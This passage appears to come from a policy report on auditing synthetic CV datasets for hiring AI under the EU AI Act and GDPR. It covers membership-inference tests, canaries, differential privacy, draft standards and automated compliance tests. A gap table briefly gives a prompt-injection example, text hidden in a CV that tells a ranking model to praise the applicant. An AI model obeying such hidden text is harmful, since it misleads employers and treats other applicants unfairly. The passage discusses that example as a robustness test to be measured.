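The code makes the evidence durable. Users can download a signed detection result with the time and a hash of the text they submitted. Anyone who replaces a detector must ensure that the new one still recognises older marks, and a company that shuts its detector down without a replacement must give the detector to the authorities. A market surveillance authority could therefore still check a CV's mark in 2035 if someone had kept the CV.

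Even a perfect mark would not show whether a dataset meets Article 10. Every CV in a nursing dataset of 10,000 could carry a valid watermark and signature even if they all described nurses who trained in the EU and never took a career break. To judge whether the CVs suit a system that ranks applicants for German hospitals, an auditor has to read them and count the backgrounds they describe. The auditor also needs a generation record that shows which CVs the provider requested and which it discarded.

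## Testing whether synthetic data exposes real people

Auditors need to read synthetic CVs, but a provider can't share them freely if they reveal something about the real applicants whose CVs the generator learned from. European data protection law may then treat the synthetic CVs as personal data. Researchers test for such leaks by training a generator with and without one person's record and checking whether an attacker can tell which version used the record. A technique called differential privacy can limit the leaks, but it makes the data least accurate for small groups, which a bias test most needs to cover.

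### How a generator gives someone away

A generator that fills in hand-written templates can't expose an applicant, because it isn't built from applicants' data. The risk comes mainly from statistical models fitted to real applications and language models fine-tuned on them. A language model that is only prompted hasn't been trained on the provider's applications, though its training text may include CVs people posted online.

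A generator should learn general patterns, for instance that most nurses have a nursing diploma. But if only one person in the source data shows a pattern, learning the pattern means learning about that person. Suppose a recruitment agency has 20,000 applicants, and only one is an organ builder who retrained as a train driver. If that career change appears in a synthetic CV, it probably comes from her record. Her current employer could work out that she has been looking for another job, even if the synthetic CV has a different age, town and school.

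*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) reports a leak of this kind in a sample of the 1994 US census. One person's country of birth was recorded as "Holland-Netherlands". When the researchers fitted a generator to data that included this person, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained somebody from Holland, compared with none when they left the person out.

### When a synthetic CV is personal data

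The GDPR covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If synthetic CVs are anonymous, a provider can share them with employers and auditors without complying with the GDPR. Otherwise, the provider needs a legal basis for sharing them, and the real applicants they relate to keep their GDPR rights.

The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, deals with AI models, so it applies to the generator rather than the CVs. Varytimidou quotes its view that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it, and the likelihood of obtaining such data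 through queries, are both insignificant. Slides from the EDPB (2025) list evidence that could support a claim of anonymity, including audits, documentation and the results of simulated attacks.

The Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed them to an outside firm with codes instead of names. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the Court considered the comments to relate to the people who wrote them, because the comments expressed personal opinions. The Board also had to tell people where their data would be sent, whether or not the recipient could identify them. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition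 of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

The judgment matters for synthetic data because it confirmed that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) explain the consequences. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the guidelines update a 2014 opinion and were open for consultation until 30 October.

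Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if they pass three tests:

- no record isolation: the data contain no unique combination of details that relates to a single person
- no linkage: nobody can connect the data to other records about the same person
- no inference: nobody can use the data to deduce something specific and meaningful about a particular person

A dataset that fails a test needs further analysis before anyone can conclude that its data are personal. The EDPB names synthetic data under the third test because someone who already knows a few facts about a person might use the dataset to deduce more.

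General patterns don't count as leaks. A recruiter might learn from synthetic CVs that the agency seldom placed people with long career breaks, and apply this to a new applicant. That inference does not come from any particular person's record. The organ builder's case is different, because the employer's inference depends on her CV having been in the source data.

Under the standard, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person whose data was used to make it, so protecting 19,999 of 20,000 applicants would not be enough. However, a correct guess about one person counts as identification only if the attacker has good reason to believe it is right.

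The answer also depends on who receives the CVs. The organ builder's employer knows her career history, so it may recognise her even if a stranger could not. If a provider is reasonably likely to send the CVs to that employer, and the employer could identify her by means reasonably likely to be used, then under the draft the CVs are personal data for both companies. An auditor who works independently can judge the data from their own position, but one who processes it on the provider's behalf must judge it from the provider's. A contract that forbids recipients to identify anyone helps, but cannot make the data anonymous by itself.

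CVs are a particularly difficult case. The EDPB considers identification more likely when each record contains many precise details, and a CV consists mostly of such details. CVs are also easy to link to real people because many people publish their career histories on professional networking sites. The draft warns that AI agents will probably make it cheaper to search for such matches, and recommends that organisations periodically reassess whether their data are still anonymous.

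The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on the same day, nevertheless suggest synthetic data as a way to collect less personal data. The two drafts are compatible, since replacing real CVs with synthetic ones can reduce the risk to applicants without removing it.

The definition of personal data could still change under a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, which is also called the Digital Omnibus. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the Council wants to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament, whose members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

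### Training with and without one applicant

The standard test for leaks is a membership-inference attack, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the source data. For the organ builder, it would work like this:

1. The tester makes two copies of the source data, one with her CV and one without it.
2. The tester fits the generator to each copy many times, because the process is partly random, and produces a synthetic dataset each time.
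3. The attacker receives the synthetic datasets in random order, without being told which copy lies behind each.
4. For each dataset, the attacker guesses whether her CV was in the source data.

In Yao and colleagues' test, the attacker first practised by training 1,000 generators on other records from the same population, adding the target person's record for half of them. The attacker counted how many synthetic records from each generator matched the target on various combinations of details, then trained a simple classifier to infer from those counts whether the person had been included.

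The true-positive rate is the share of datasets made with the CV for which the attacker answers "included". The false-positive rate is the same share for datasets made without it. Suppose there are 500 datasets of each kind, and the attacker answers "included" for 60 of those made with the CV and 5 of those made without it. The true-positive rate is then 60 / 500 = 12%, and the false-positive rate is 5 / 500 = 1%. An attacker who guessed at random would have about equal rates.

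Counting correct guesses can understate the risk, so comparing attacks at a low false-positive rate is more informative. This attacker is right only 555 times out of 1,000 overall, but 60 times out of 65 when it answers "included".

Researchers also report the AUC, which summarises an attack's performance across all false-positive rates. It is the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the record than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

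Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if the CVs came from an agency that specialises in placing former prisoners. The test also helps assess other risks. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) note in *The Canary's Echo* that data which resist membership inference also resist more damaging attacks, such as reconstructing a person's whole record.

The test closely resembles a legal one that the EDPB suggests for cases where nobody can trace how an inference came about. It compares two versions of the anonymised data, one made with the person's record and one without it. An inference that works only with the first version depends on that person's record. But a successful attack in a laboratory doesn't settle the legal question, because the law considers only means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and few employers would fit 1,000 generators to find out whether one employee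 had applied elsewhere.

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso published the first systematic privacy evaluation of tables of synthetic data in 2022, and showed that unusual people were especially vulnerable. Anonymeter, an open-source tool described the same year, measures how easily an attacker can single people out, link records and infer details, which were the three criteria in the 2014 opinion. The new draft revises those criteria, so a provider that relies on an old Anonymeter report would need to check that it still covers the right risks.

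### Planting invented CVs

Repeating the procedure for each of 20,000 applicants would take far too much computing, especially with a language model. Meeus and colleagues tested 1,000 records at once by planting artificial ones, known as canaries, in the source data.

They used two public collections, which contained 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and 120,000 news articles. They planted each canary at random, with a 50% chance. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023, on the data and had it write as many synthetic texts as there were originals. The attacker saw only the synthetic texts.

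In the most successful attack, the attacker counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the synthetic text and used these counts to calculate how likely each canary's wording was. The attacker then divided this likelihood by the average likelihood from four comparison models, two of which had been trained on the canary. A high ratio suggested that the canary had been planted.

The attack reached an AUC of 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news when the canaries were ordinary reviews and articles, each planted 12 times. When the researchers planted canaries 16 times and varied the canaries' design, the best AUC was 0.76 for reviews and 0.72 for news. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker detected 6% to 10% of the planted reviews and 4% to 9% of the planted articles, depending on the design. The best result for reviews amounts to about 50 correct detections and five false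 alarms.

The language model hardly ever copied whole sentences. In one test with 50-word canaries, the synthetic reviews contained an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs when it had been planted in the training data and 28.0 when it hadn't. A provider that searches its synthetic CVs for sentences from real ones could therefore find none and still have a leak.

Canaries made of random-looking text were poor tests because the model memorised them well but seldom reproduced traces of them when asked for a normal review. The most detectable canaries mostly began like ordinary text and ended unusually. In a CV, that might be a conventional summary of a warehouse supervisor's experience followed by an improbable list of duties. A provider that planted only gibberish might detect little leakage even if its synthetic data exposed real people.

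The figures don't translate directly to hiring. A real applicant's CV may appear only once in the source data, not 12 or 16 times, which would make it harder to detect. But the results are for one attack, and a better one might detect more. The experiment also used short reviews and news articles, whereas a CV is longer and full of details about one person.

Access to the model made the attack far stronger, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.999. An attacker with only the synthetic text needed a canary to appear 8 to 16 times as often to do as well. Auditors could rerun an open-weight generator if they were given a copy, but if the provider fine-tuned it on real CVs, the copy may reveal much more about applicants than the synthetic CVs do. It would be safer to let the auditor run the generator on the provider's computers.

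Planted CVs suit an outside audit because they don't describe real people. An auditor could write 1,000 of them, choose 500 at random and give the provider only those to plant. The auditor would then try to detect them in the synthetic CVs without reading any real applications. The provider would have to agree to this before training and also train the comparison models. It would probably want to retrain the final generator without the planted CVs, so the auditor would need to check that nothing else had changed.

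### Why distance from real CVs is a poor test

Many companies use a check that takes less work, called distance to closest record. For each synthetic CV, the provider finds the most similar real CV in the source data and measures how much they differ. It does the same for a set of real CVs that the generator never saw, then usually compares the closest 5% in each set. The dataset passes if the synthetic CVs are no closer to the source data than the unseen real ones.

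The check is good at catching a generator that copies whole records, but it misses the exposure of the organ builder because it gives a revealing field no more weight than any other. Suppose each CV has 12 fields and the distance is the number of fields that differ. A synthetic CV that shares only her rare former occupation differs from hers in the other 11 fields, so the two CVs count as very different.

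To test how much this matters, Yao and colleagues combined three well-known generators with three sets of census or bank records, produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, and applied the distance check and two similar ones. Every dataset passed in seven of the nine combinations, yet membership attacks on 100 unusual people in each combination often succeeded.

For one combination, the researchers attacked all 1,000 people in the source data. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200, although every synthetic dataset had passed the checks. The person from Holland was the most exposed in the study, with an AUC of 0.94 in a different combination. The synthetic records that exposed this person weren't the ones closest to the person's own record.

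Diffusion models, newer generators that produce records by gradually removing random noise, did no better in the same study. All the synthetic datasets passed the distance check, but on most of them, an attacker who saw only the synthetic data could identify more than 5% of the people in the source data with no false alarms.

The check can also overstate the risk when real records are naturally alike, as *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) explains. If 800 applicants have almost the same warehouse career, a synthetic warehouse worker will closely resemble several of them without depending on any one. The check also summarises the whole dataset, so it can hide serious leaks about a few people.

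Privacy scores can themselves reveal personal data. Yao and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed entire training records by repeatedly querying a generator and its privacy checks. A provider that lets outsiders submit CVs and see the distances might expose applicants in the same way. A minimum group size, like the one the Barcelona researchers set for employers' names, addresses rare details more directly than a distance check, though it can't cover every combination of details that could identify someone.

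### A limit on what any attacker can learn

Membership tests show how well known attacks work, but a future attack might work better. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that holds for every attack. It requires the generator's output to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record was in the source data. For any set of possible outputs:

P(output with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without the record) + δ

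The same must hold with the two cases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) allows a small exception and should be close to zero.

The limit on attackers follows directly. Consider all the outputs that would lead an attacker to answer "included". Their probability with the record is the true-positive rate, and their probability without it is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

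true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With δ near zero and a false-positive rate of 1%, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% |
| 5 | 148.4 | No useful limit |

At ε = 5, the formula gives 148%, which is no limit. Swapping the two cases gives a limit of about 99.3%, which is barely more protective. A provider that advertises "differentially private CVs" without stating ε has therefore said almost nothing about how strong the privacy guarantee is.

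Attacks may fail even when ε is too large to rule them out mathematically. A provider could set ε at 5 and then use planted CVs to test how well attacks work in practice. Such a test can also reveal faulty software. If an attacker reliably detects 10% of CVs that the provider planted once each, with a 1% false-positive rate, ε must be at least ln(10) ≈ 2.3, so a claim that ε = 1 would be false.

The guarantee weakens each time the provider uses the real data again. If the provider fits four new generators to the same applications over a year, each with ε = 1, the total is ε = 4, and the highest possible true-positive rate rises from 2.7% to 55%. Generating more CVs from a generator that has already been fitted does not weaken the guarantee further.

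An applicant's protection also depends on what counts as one record. Some applicants send an agency a new CV every year. If the guarantee covers one CV and an applicant has five in the database, the guarantee for that applicant is weaker, with an ε five times as large.

### What the noise does to small groups

Differential privacy adds random noise while the generator learns. The noise has to hide the presence of any one person, so it is the same size whether a group has 40 members or 8,000. It hardly matters for the large group, but it can overwhelm the patterns in the small one.

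Suppose a simple statistical generator learns from 50 tables of counts, such as disability by occupation or age by degree, and divides ε equally among them. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, adds noise to each count with a standard deviation of √2 divided by that table's share of ε. If the total is ε = 1, each table gets 0.02, and the typical error is 1.41 / 0.02 ≈ 71 people. With ε = 5, it is about 14.

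| Applicants in the group | Typical error with ε = 1 | Typical error with ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 with a vocational diploma | 1% | 0.2% |
| 400 with a foreign nursing diploma | 18% | 4% |
| 40 deaf applicants with a degree | 177% | 35% |

With ε = 1, the generator might use a count of 0 deaf graduates, or 110. With ε = 5, the count becomes roughly usable, but the privacy guarantee is almost worthless. Better methods reduce the error by choosing fewer tables or dividing ε more cleverly. They still have to add enough noise to hide one person, and one person is a much larger share of a small group.

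In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2022), Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro compared three differentially private generators. Some made small groups larger in the synthetic data, and others made them even smaller. In both cases, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy for small groups than for large ones. Stadler and colleagues tested synthetic data more broadly and found that it either failed to stop privacy attacks or lost much of its usefulness.

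The accuracy lost by protecting privacy depends heavily on the amount of data. A job board with two million applications might have 4,000 deaf graduates, and an error of 71 would be under 2% of them. Large platforms can therefore offer both strong privacy and reasonably accurate data on small groups, while a specialist recruitment agency may have to choose between them.

### Choosing between privacy and representativeness

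Article 10 of the AI Act requires sufficiently representative data, but noise added to protect privacy makes data less representative of the groups most likely to suffer unnoticed discrimination. Leaving out the noise can also harm these groups, because membership attacks most easily expose people with unusual careers or rare combinations of characteristics. A provider that protects privacy strictly enough to keep a deaf organ builder from being recognised in the synthetic CVs could end up leaving that person out altogether.

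The provider has several partial solutions. It could, for example, use a differentially private generator for the general mix of applicants and write template CVs for small groups. The templates expose nobody and suit paired tests, but they are unlikely to reveal that a ranker penalises deaf applicants for some unexpected feature of their careers.

Alternatively, the provider could accept that its synthetic CVs are personal data and protect them accordingly. The GDPR doesn't forbid using them. The provider could add little or no noise, keep the CVs on a restricted server, and let an auditor examine them there. Using less noise preserves small groups better, but the provider couldn't publish the dataset or send it to every employer that asks.

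If neither approach works, the provider may need to use real sensitive data under Article 4a, which allows this only when synthetic data would not be effective. A table like the one above would help justify that use, because an authority can check a statement such as "at ε = 1, the typical error for deaf graduates exceeds the size of the group".

Combining templates with a private generator seems the best starting point for most providers because it lets them share the data. A provider with a very small source dataset might do better with templates alone.

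### What a provider would have to write down

The AI Act doesn't mention ε or membership inference, but Annex IV requires providers to describe, in their technical documentation, decisions about any trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopt to meet the high-risk requirements. Giving up some accuracy for small groups to protect applicants' privacy is arguably such a trade-off. A provider could reply that this requirement covers the ranker's design, not the design of the generator that supplied its data.

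The EDPB's draft is more direct. It asks organisations to document how they made data anonymous and how they tested the result, and to keep this record afterwards. Like the provider's reasons for using sensitive data, this record might not reach a market surveillance authority unless the provider also includes it in the technical documentation. A useful version would cover:

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
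|---|---|
| The number of real CVs, and how many came from each group | To judge how much noise the smallest groups could bear |
| ε, δ and whether they protect a CV or a person | To calculate the limit on attackers |
| Every generator fitted to the same CVs | To add up the total ε |
| The attacks tried, and what the attacker knew | To tell a serious test from an easy one |
| True-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate, for the most exposed people as well as on average | To find leaks that an average hides |
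| Each group's size and characteristics before and after generation | To see which groups the noise distorted |
| The options rejected, with reasons | To judge whether the trade-off was sensible |

Some of these entries could themselves expose people. If the record states that the source data contained exactly one deaf organ builder, it reveals what the noise was added to hide. The provider could publish rounded figures and show the exact ones only to the authority, which must keep them confidential.

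An auditor can check the arithmetic in such a record without any real CVs, but can't confirm that the provider used the stated ε or tested its attacks on the records of the people most at risk. Those checks require the generator's code and supervised access to the source data. The EDPB counts prompt deletion of the source data in a company's favour when the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. If the provider does delete the data promptly, the auditor has to finish these checks first, as with the donated CVs, possibly years before any rejected applicant complains.

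## Draft standards and automated compliance checks

The AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data and "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure for either. European technical standards are supposed to make these requirements testable, and two researchers have written software that checks them automatically. The standards and the software both leave important choices to the provider, and the published outlines of the data standards have no heading for synthetic data. A provider that wants outsiders to be able to audit its synthetic CVs therefore has to design most of the audit record itself.

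### What a harmonised standard does

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Drafts do not create this presumption, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Following a standard is voluntary, and an authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that a system does not meet the requirements.

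Under the presumption of conformity, the provider of a CV ranker shows that it used the standard's method, and the authority must then explain why that was not enough. Otherwise, the provider must persuade the authority that its 10,000 synthetic CVs are representative.

Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has become a harmonised standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October. It covers how a provider organises its work, the subject of Article 17. The consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), devoted at most a page to data management. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore claim the presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for the quality of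 its CVs.

Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, do not get a presumption of conformity with the Act from that certificate. The European Commission examined the standard and rejected it for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's.

### Where the drafts stand

*Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), from Danish Standards, and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, describe where the standards stood in July 2026. The German standards body DIN has since listed a draft on bias. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

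| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | With the Commission in July, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation open until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July |
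| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July |

EN 18286 took about a year from consultation to citation. If the bias draft takes as long, the Commission will cite it in November 2027, a few weeks before the high-risk duties begin, and providers will have to build their datasets before they know the final text.

The dataset standard matters most for synthetic CVs. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and it covers any training, validation or test data. That includes synthetic data. But the standard could specify how to measure, for example, the difference between the ages in a dataset and the ages of real applicants without setting a maximum acceptable difference.

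*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the dataset and bias drafts as they stood in June 2025. Davenport leads the working group that writes them. The dataset outline had chapters on raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use, but neither draft had a heading for synthetic data. For a CV written by a language model, "raw data" could mean the model's first output, before any filter, or the real applications the generator was based on.

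The outline's item on the "semantic independence" of test data could be very useful, though. This presumably means test examples shouldn't paraphrase training examples. If a generator writes "managed six nurses" in a training CV and "led a nursing team of six" in a test CV, a search for duplicates would miss the overlap, and the ranker's measured accuracy would be too high. The provider can reduce the risk by assigning each invented person to either training or testing before the generator writes any CVs.

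The working group was not standardising the old Article 10(5), the predecessor of Article 4a on sensitive data. Davenport explained that the paragraph gave a conditional permission, not a requirement, and that the committee lacked prior work and expertise in the area. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary". Article 4a now contains the same phrase, so providers may have no standard to help them decide when synthetic data are good enough.

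CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), follows Article 12 closely. Its contents include events for monitoring after sale and for helping the deployer monitor operation, with detailed records only for remote biometric identification. It is therefore unlikely to fill the gap in the Act's rules about how a generator made its CVs. ISO/IEC 25590, an international project listed by Portail Qualité, is more relevant because it will give guidance on the quality of generative AI's output. But it is not among the European drafts written for the Act, so following it would not by itself give a presumption of compliance.

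### The dispute over who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is choosing how to measure bias in systems that affect people's jobs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate this work and that the public can't see whom the experts represent. This objection is stronger here than it would be for a standard on plug dimensions, because choosing between conflicting definitions of fairness is a moral and legal decision. The Commission itself originally asked the two bodies for standards that minimise risks to fundamental rights, in a request quoted in *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of their role.

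Trade unions, which represent many of the people that hiring software ranks, have struggled to influence the draft standards. In slides for a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. It called its right to give an opinion "nice to have", with "limited teeth". The 34 national standards bodies cast the votes, and the confederation does not have an expert in each one.

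The European Commission replied that companies are the main users of standards and that the work needs their technical knowledge. It pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Commission officials attend the meetings, anyone can comment on a draft during public consultation, and the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. Parliament and the member states can object afterwards.

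These are real safeguards, but outsiders can't check the headcount, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. They could also learn little from a headcount about who has the time to write the text. The Commission accepts that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. That limit is reasonable for a file format but much less reassuring for a measure of fairness, where the technical content includes the value judgement.

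More openness would help, and the law may yet require it. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Court has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* followed on 27 November 2026. The Commission has also proposed a new regulation on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

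### Seven gaps between the Act and generative systems

Some engineers are already automating compliance checks without waiting for the standards. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15, and parts of the rules on general-purpose models and marking, into 43 automatic pass-or-fail tests. Paul and Nandy first identified seven gaps where the high-risk requirements, which they think were drafted for predictive software, fit generative AI badly. Their examples come from financial advice and marketing, so the last column below applies each gap to hiring.

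| Gap | The difficulty | What it could look like in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Varying output (Article 10) | The same input can produce different outputs | A nurse's CV scores 67 on Monday and 75 on Tuesday |
| Origin of training data (Articles 11 and 53) | A company must rely on its supplier's summary for the base model, but document the data it adds | A provider can trace its 2,000 fine-tuning CVs but not the text behind the model |
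| Continuous conformity (Article 9) | Small changes alter behaviour without clearly requiring a new assessment | New instructions to the model reorder the shortlist |
| Oversight at speed (Article 14) | The system acts before a person can intervene | An AI agent reads, scores and rejects an application in two seconds |
| Open-ended robustness (Article 15) | There is no fixed list of right answers to test against | Text hidden in a CV tells the model to praise the applicant |
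| Emergent risk (Article 9) | Abilities appear that nobody foresaw | The model starts to infer illness from career breaks |
| Generative fairness (Article 10) | Bias can lie in tone instead of a decision | The model calls one applicant "capable" and an equal one "promising with support" |

Some of these gaps are more convincing than others. Article 10 governs datasets, so a score that changes from day to day fits better under Article 15, which requires consistent performance. Whether a hiring system acts too fast for human oversight is a design choice, since a provider can easily make rejections wait for a recruiter. Continuous conformity is the most serious gap for synthetic data, since retraining on a new batch of CVs can change a ranking considerably.

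*Governance-as-Code* addresses that gap by comparing hashes. Its main example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. When somebody rebuilds the collection, its hash no longer matches the one recorded at the last assessment, and the software requires a new assessment. A provider of a CV ranker could apply the same rule to its synthetic dataset.

The tests run before deployment, at release, and while the system is in use. Each result goes into a file indexed by the article it concerns. An authority that wanted the evidence on human oversight could search for Article 14 instead of reading several hundred pages.

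### Turning "appropriate" into a number

For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate a minimum pass rate from three declared figures:

threshold = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose a provider claims that its ranker resists 95% of attempts to manipulate it with text hidden in CVs. If the tolerated drop is three percentage points and the floor is 90%, the threshold is 92%, so an update that scores 93% passes and one that scores 91% fails.

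Without a floor, a provider can lower its threshold under the formula by claiming less. A provider that claims 85% and tolerates a ten-point drop would have a threshold of 75%, but the floor raises it to 90%. The floor alone sets the threshold when claims are low, which is when a check is most needed. No harmonised standard sets a floor for hiring yet, and the provider picks the benchmark used instead.

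The software also checks that the threshold is at least as high as the floor. The formula already guarantees this, so the check can fail only if someone typed in a different number.

Paul and Nandy are open about the subjectivity. They aim to record all three figures with their sources, so that an assessor can dispute them instead of finding an unexplained constant in a script. This is clearly better than a report that says only that robustness was "appropriate".

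### Eight measures of biased wording

Bias in free text needs something to count. *Governance-as-Code* sends the same request many times, changing only a demographic detail such as age band, nationality or inferred gender, and measures eight features of each answer:

- how positive the recommendation is
- whether it stresses risks or opportunities
- how often it hedges, with words such as "might"
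- how many direct instructions it gives
- its reading level
- how many claims it makes per 100 tokens
- how often it adds a disclaimer or refuses
- how many specific figures it offers

The software then tests whether any feature differs between groups by more than chance would explain. Running eight tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so Paul and Nandy apply the Holm correction, which sets stricter thresholds for significance. At an overall level of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, the next below 0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.0071, and so on until one misses its threshold.

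These measures suit a tool that writes a paragraph about each applicant for recruiters to read. They could reveal that summaries of women's CVs contain more hedging than summaries of otherwise identical CVs from men. They don't measure who gets shortlisted, so a provider would still need paired tests of the scores. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the eight proxies will miss any bias they don't measure.

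The pass rule also favors small tests. A system passes if no feature shows a significant difference, and small tests rarely detect one. A provider that sends 20 requests is more likely to pass than one that sends 2,000, even if both have the same biased system. A better rule would require the provider to show that any difference is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, which requires a large enough test.

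### Two systems and twelve findings

Paul and Nandy tried the software on two companies' systems and compared it with manual audits by lawyers and engineers. Neither system was for hiring. One was a chatbot that answered about 12,000 users' queries a day with regulated advice. They treated it as high-risk because it fell under the Act's entry on creditworthiness. The other system wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day and was subject only to limited-risk duties.

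The software found the same eight problems that the manual audit of the chatbot had confirmed. Weekly rebuilds of the document collection had raised the rate of false statements from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody had reassessed the system. Three of the eight wording measures varied with the user's implied demographics. The company didn't log the model's temperature setting for each request, so it couldn't explain two contradictory answers to the same question. A third of the 42,000 fine-tuning examples came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

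The software also matched all four findings for the marketing system, which put no machine-readable mark on its texts. That system's safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful output but let through 34% of claims designed to be technically true and misleading. A filter for synthetic CVs could easily have the same weakness. It could catch an impossible date, such as a nurse qualifying at age nine, but miss a label that undervalues a foreign diploma.

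The chatbot audit took 18 hours with the software and 72 without it. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures it had flagged, so most of the saving came from collecting evidence faster.

Twelve matches out of twelve is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A tool that misses a fifth of all problems would still find all twelve about 7% of the time if the findings were independent. Paul and Nandy do not report the number of false alarms, and their "43/43" coverage result refers to their own list of criteria. They acknowledge that they also measured both systems against their own reading of the Act. The paper supports using such software to prepare an audit, but two systems are far too few to show that it could replace an audit.

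### Who justifies the provider's threshold

In *Governance-as-Code*, the provider declares a threshold and gives its reasons, and an assessor can contest them. But for hiring systems, the provider assesses its own system before sale. Its lawyers may dispute a figure its engineers chose, but no outsider has to see it until an authority investigates or a customer insists on seeing it.

There are good reasons to let providers propose thresholds. They know what their system is for, and a single figure would not suit every employer. A shortlisting gap of two percentage points is measurable for a supermarket with 50,000 applicants but meaningless for a museum with 40. A fixed figure could also become a target, with every provider doing only enough to meet it.

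A provider that sets its own threshold has an interest in a lenient one, and it may already know its test results when it chooses. If it measures a gap of 4.1 points and then declares that 5 is acceptable, the record would look the same as if it had chosen 5 beforehand. The provider could show that it set its thresholds in advance by lodging a dated, signed list of them with a third party before it runs the tests.

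The standards could remove some of the discretion. The European Commission reviews them against a checklist, which says a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and contain reproducible tests. A dataset standard that defined a metric but let each provider choose any pass mark would arguably fail that review. A more sensible standard would set the metric, the minimum sample and a default limit, and require written reasons for any departure. An auditor could then concentrate on the departures.

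### What a generation record would contain

Neither the Act nor the published outlines of the standards contain a template for a generation record, which describes how a provider made a synthetic dataset. A useful template for synthetic CVs would have eight parts.

| Part | What the provider records | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data and legal basis | Which real records it used, where they came from and its GDPR grounds, or that it used none | Check whether it was entitled to use them |
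| Generator version | The exact model or program, its supplier and the dates of use | Find out whether the generator changed halfway |
| Prompts | Every instruction, template and example CV | See whether the provider asked for different careers for different groups |
| Settings and random seeds | Temperature, seeds and software versions | Try to produce the same CVs again |
| Filters | The code or criteria, and the order of the steps | Run the filter again on every CV |
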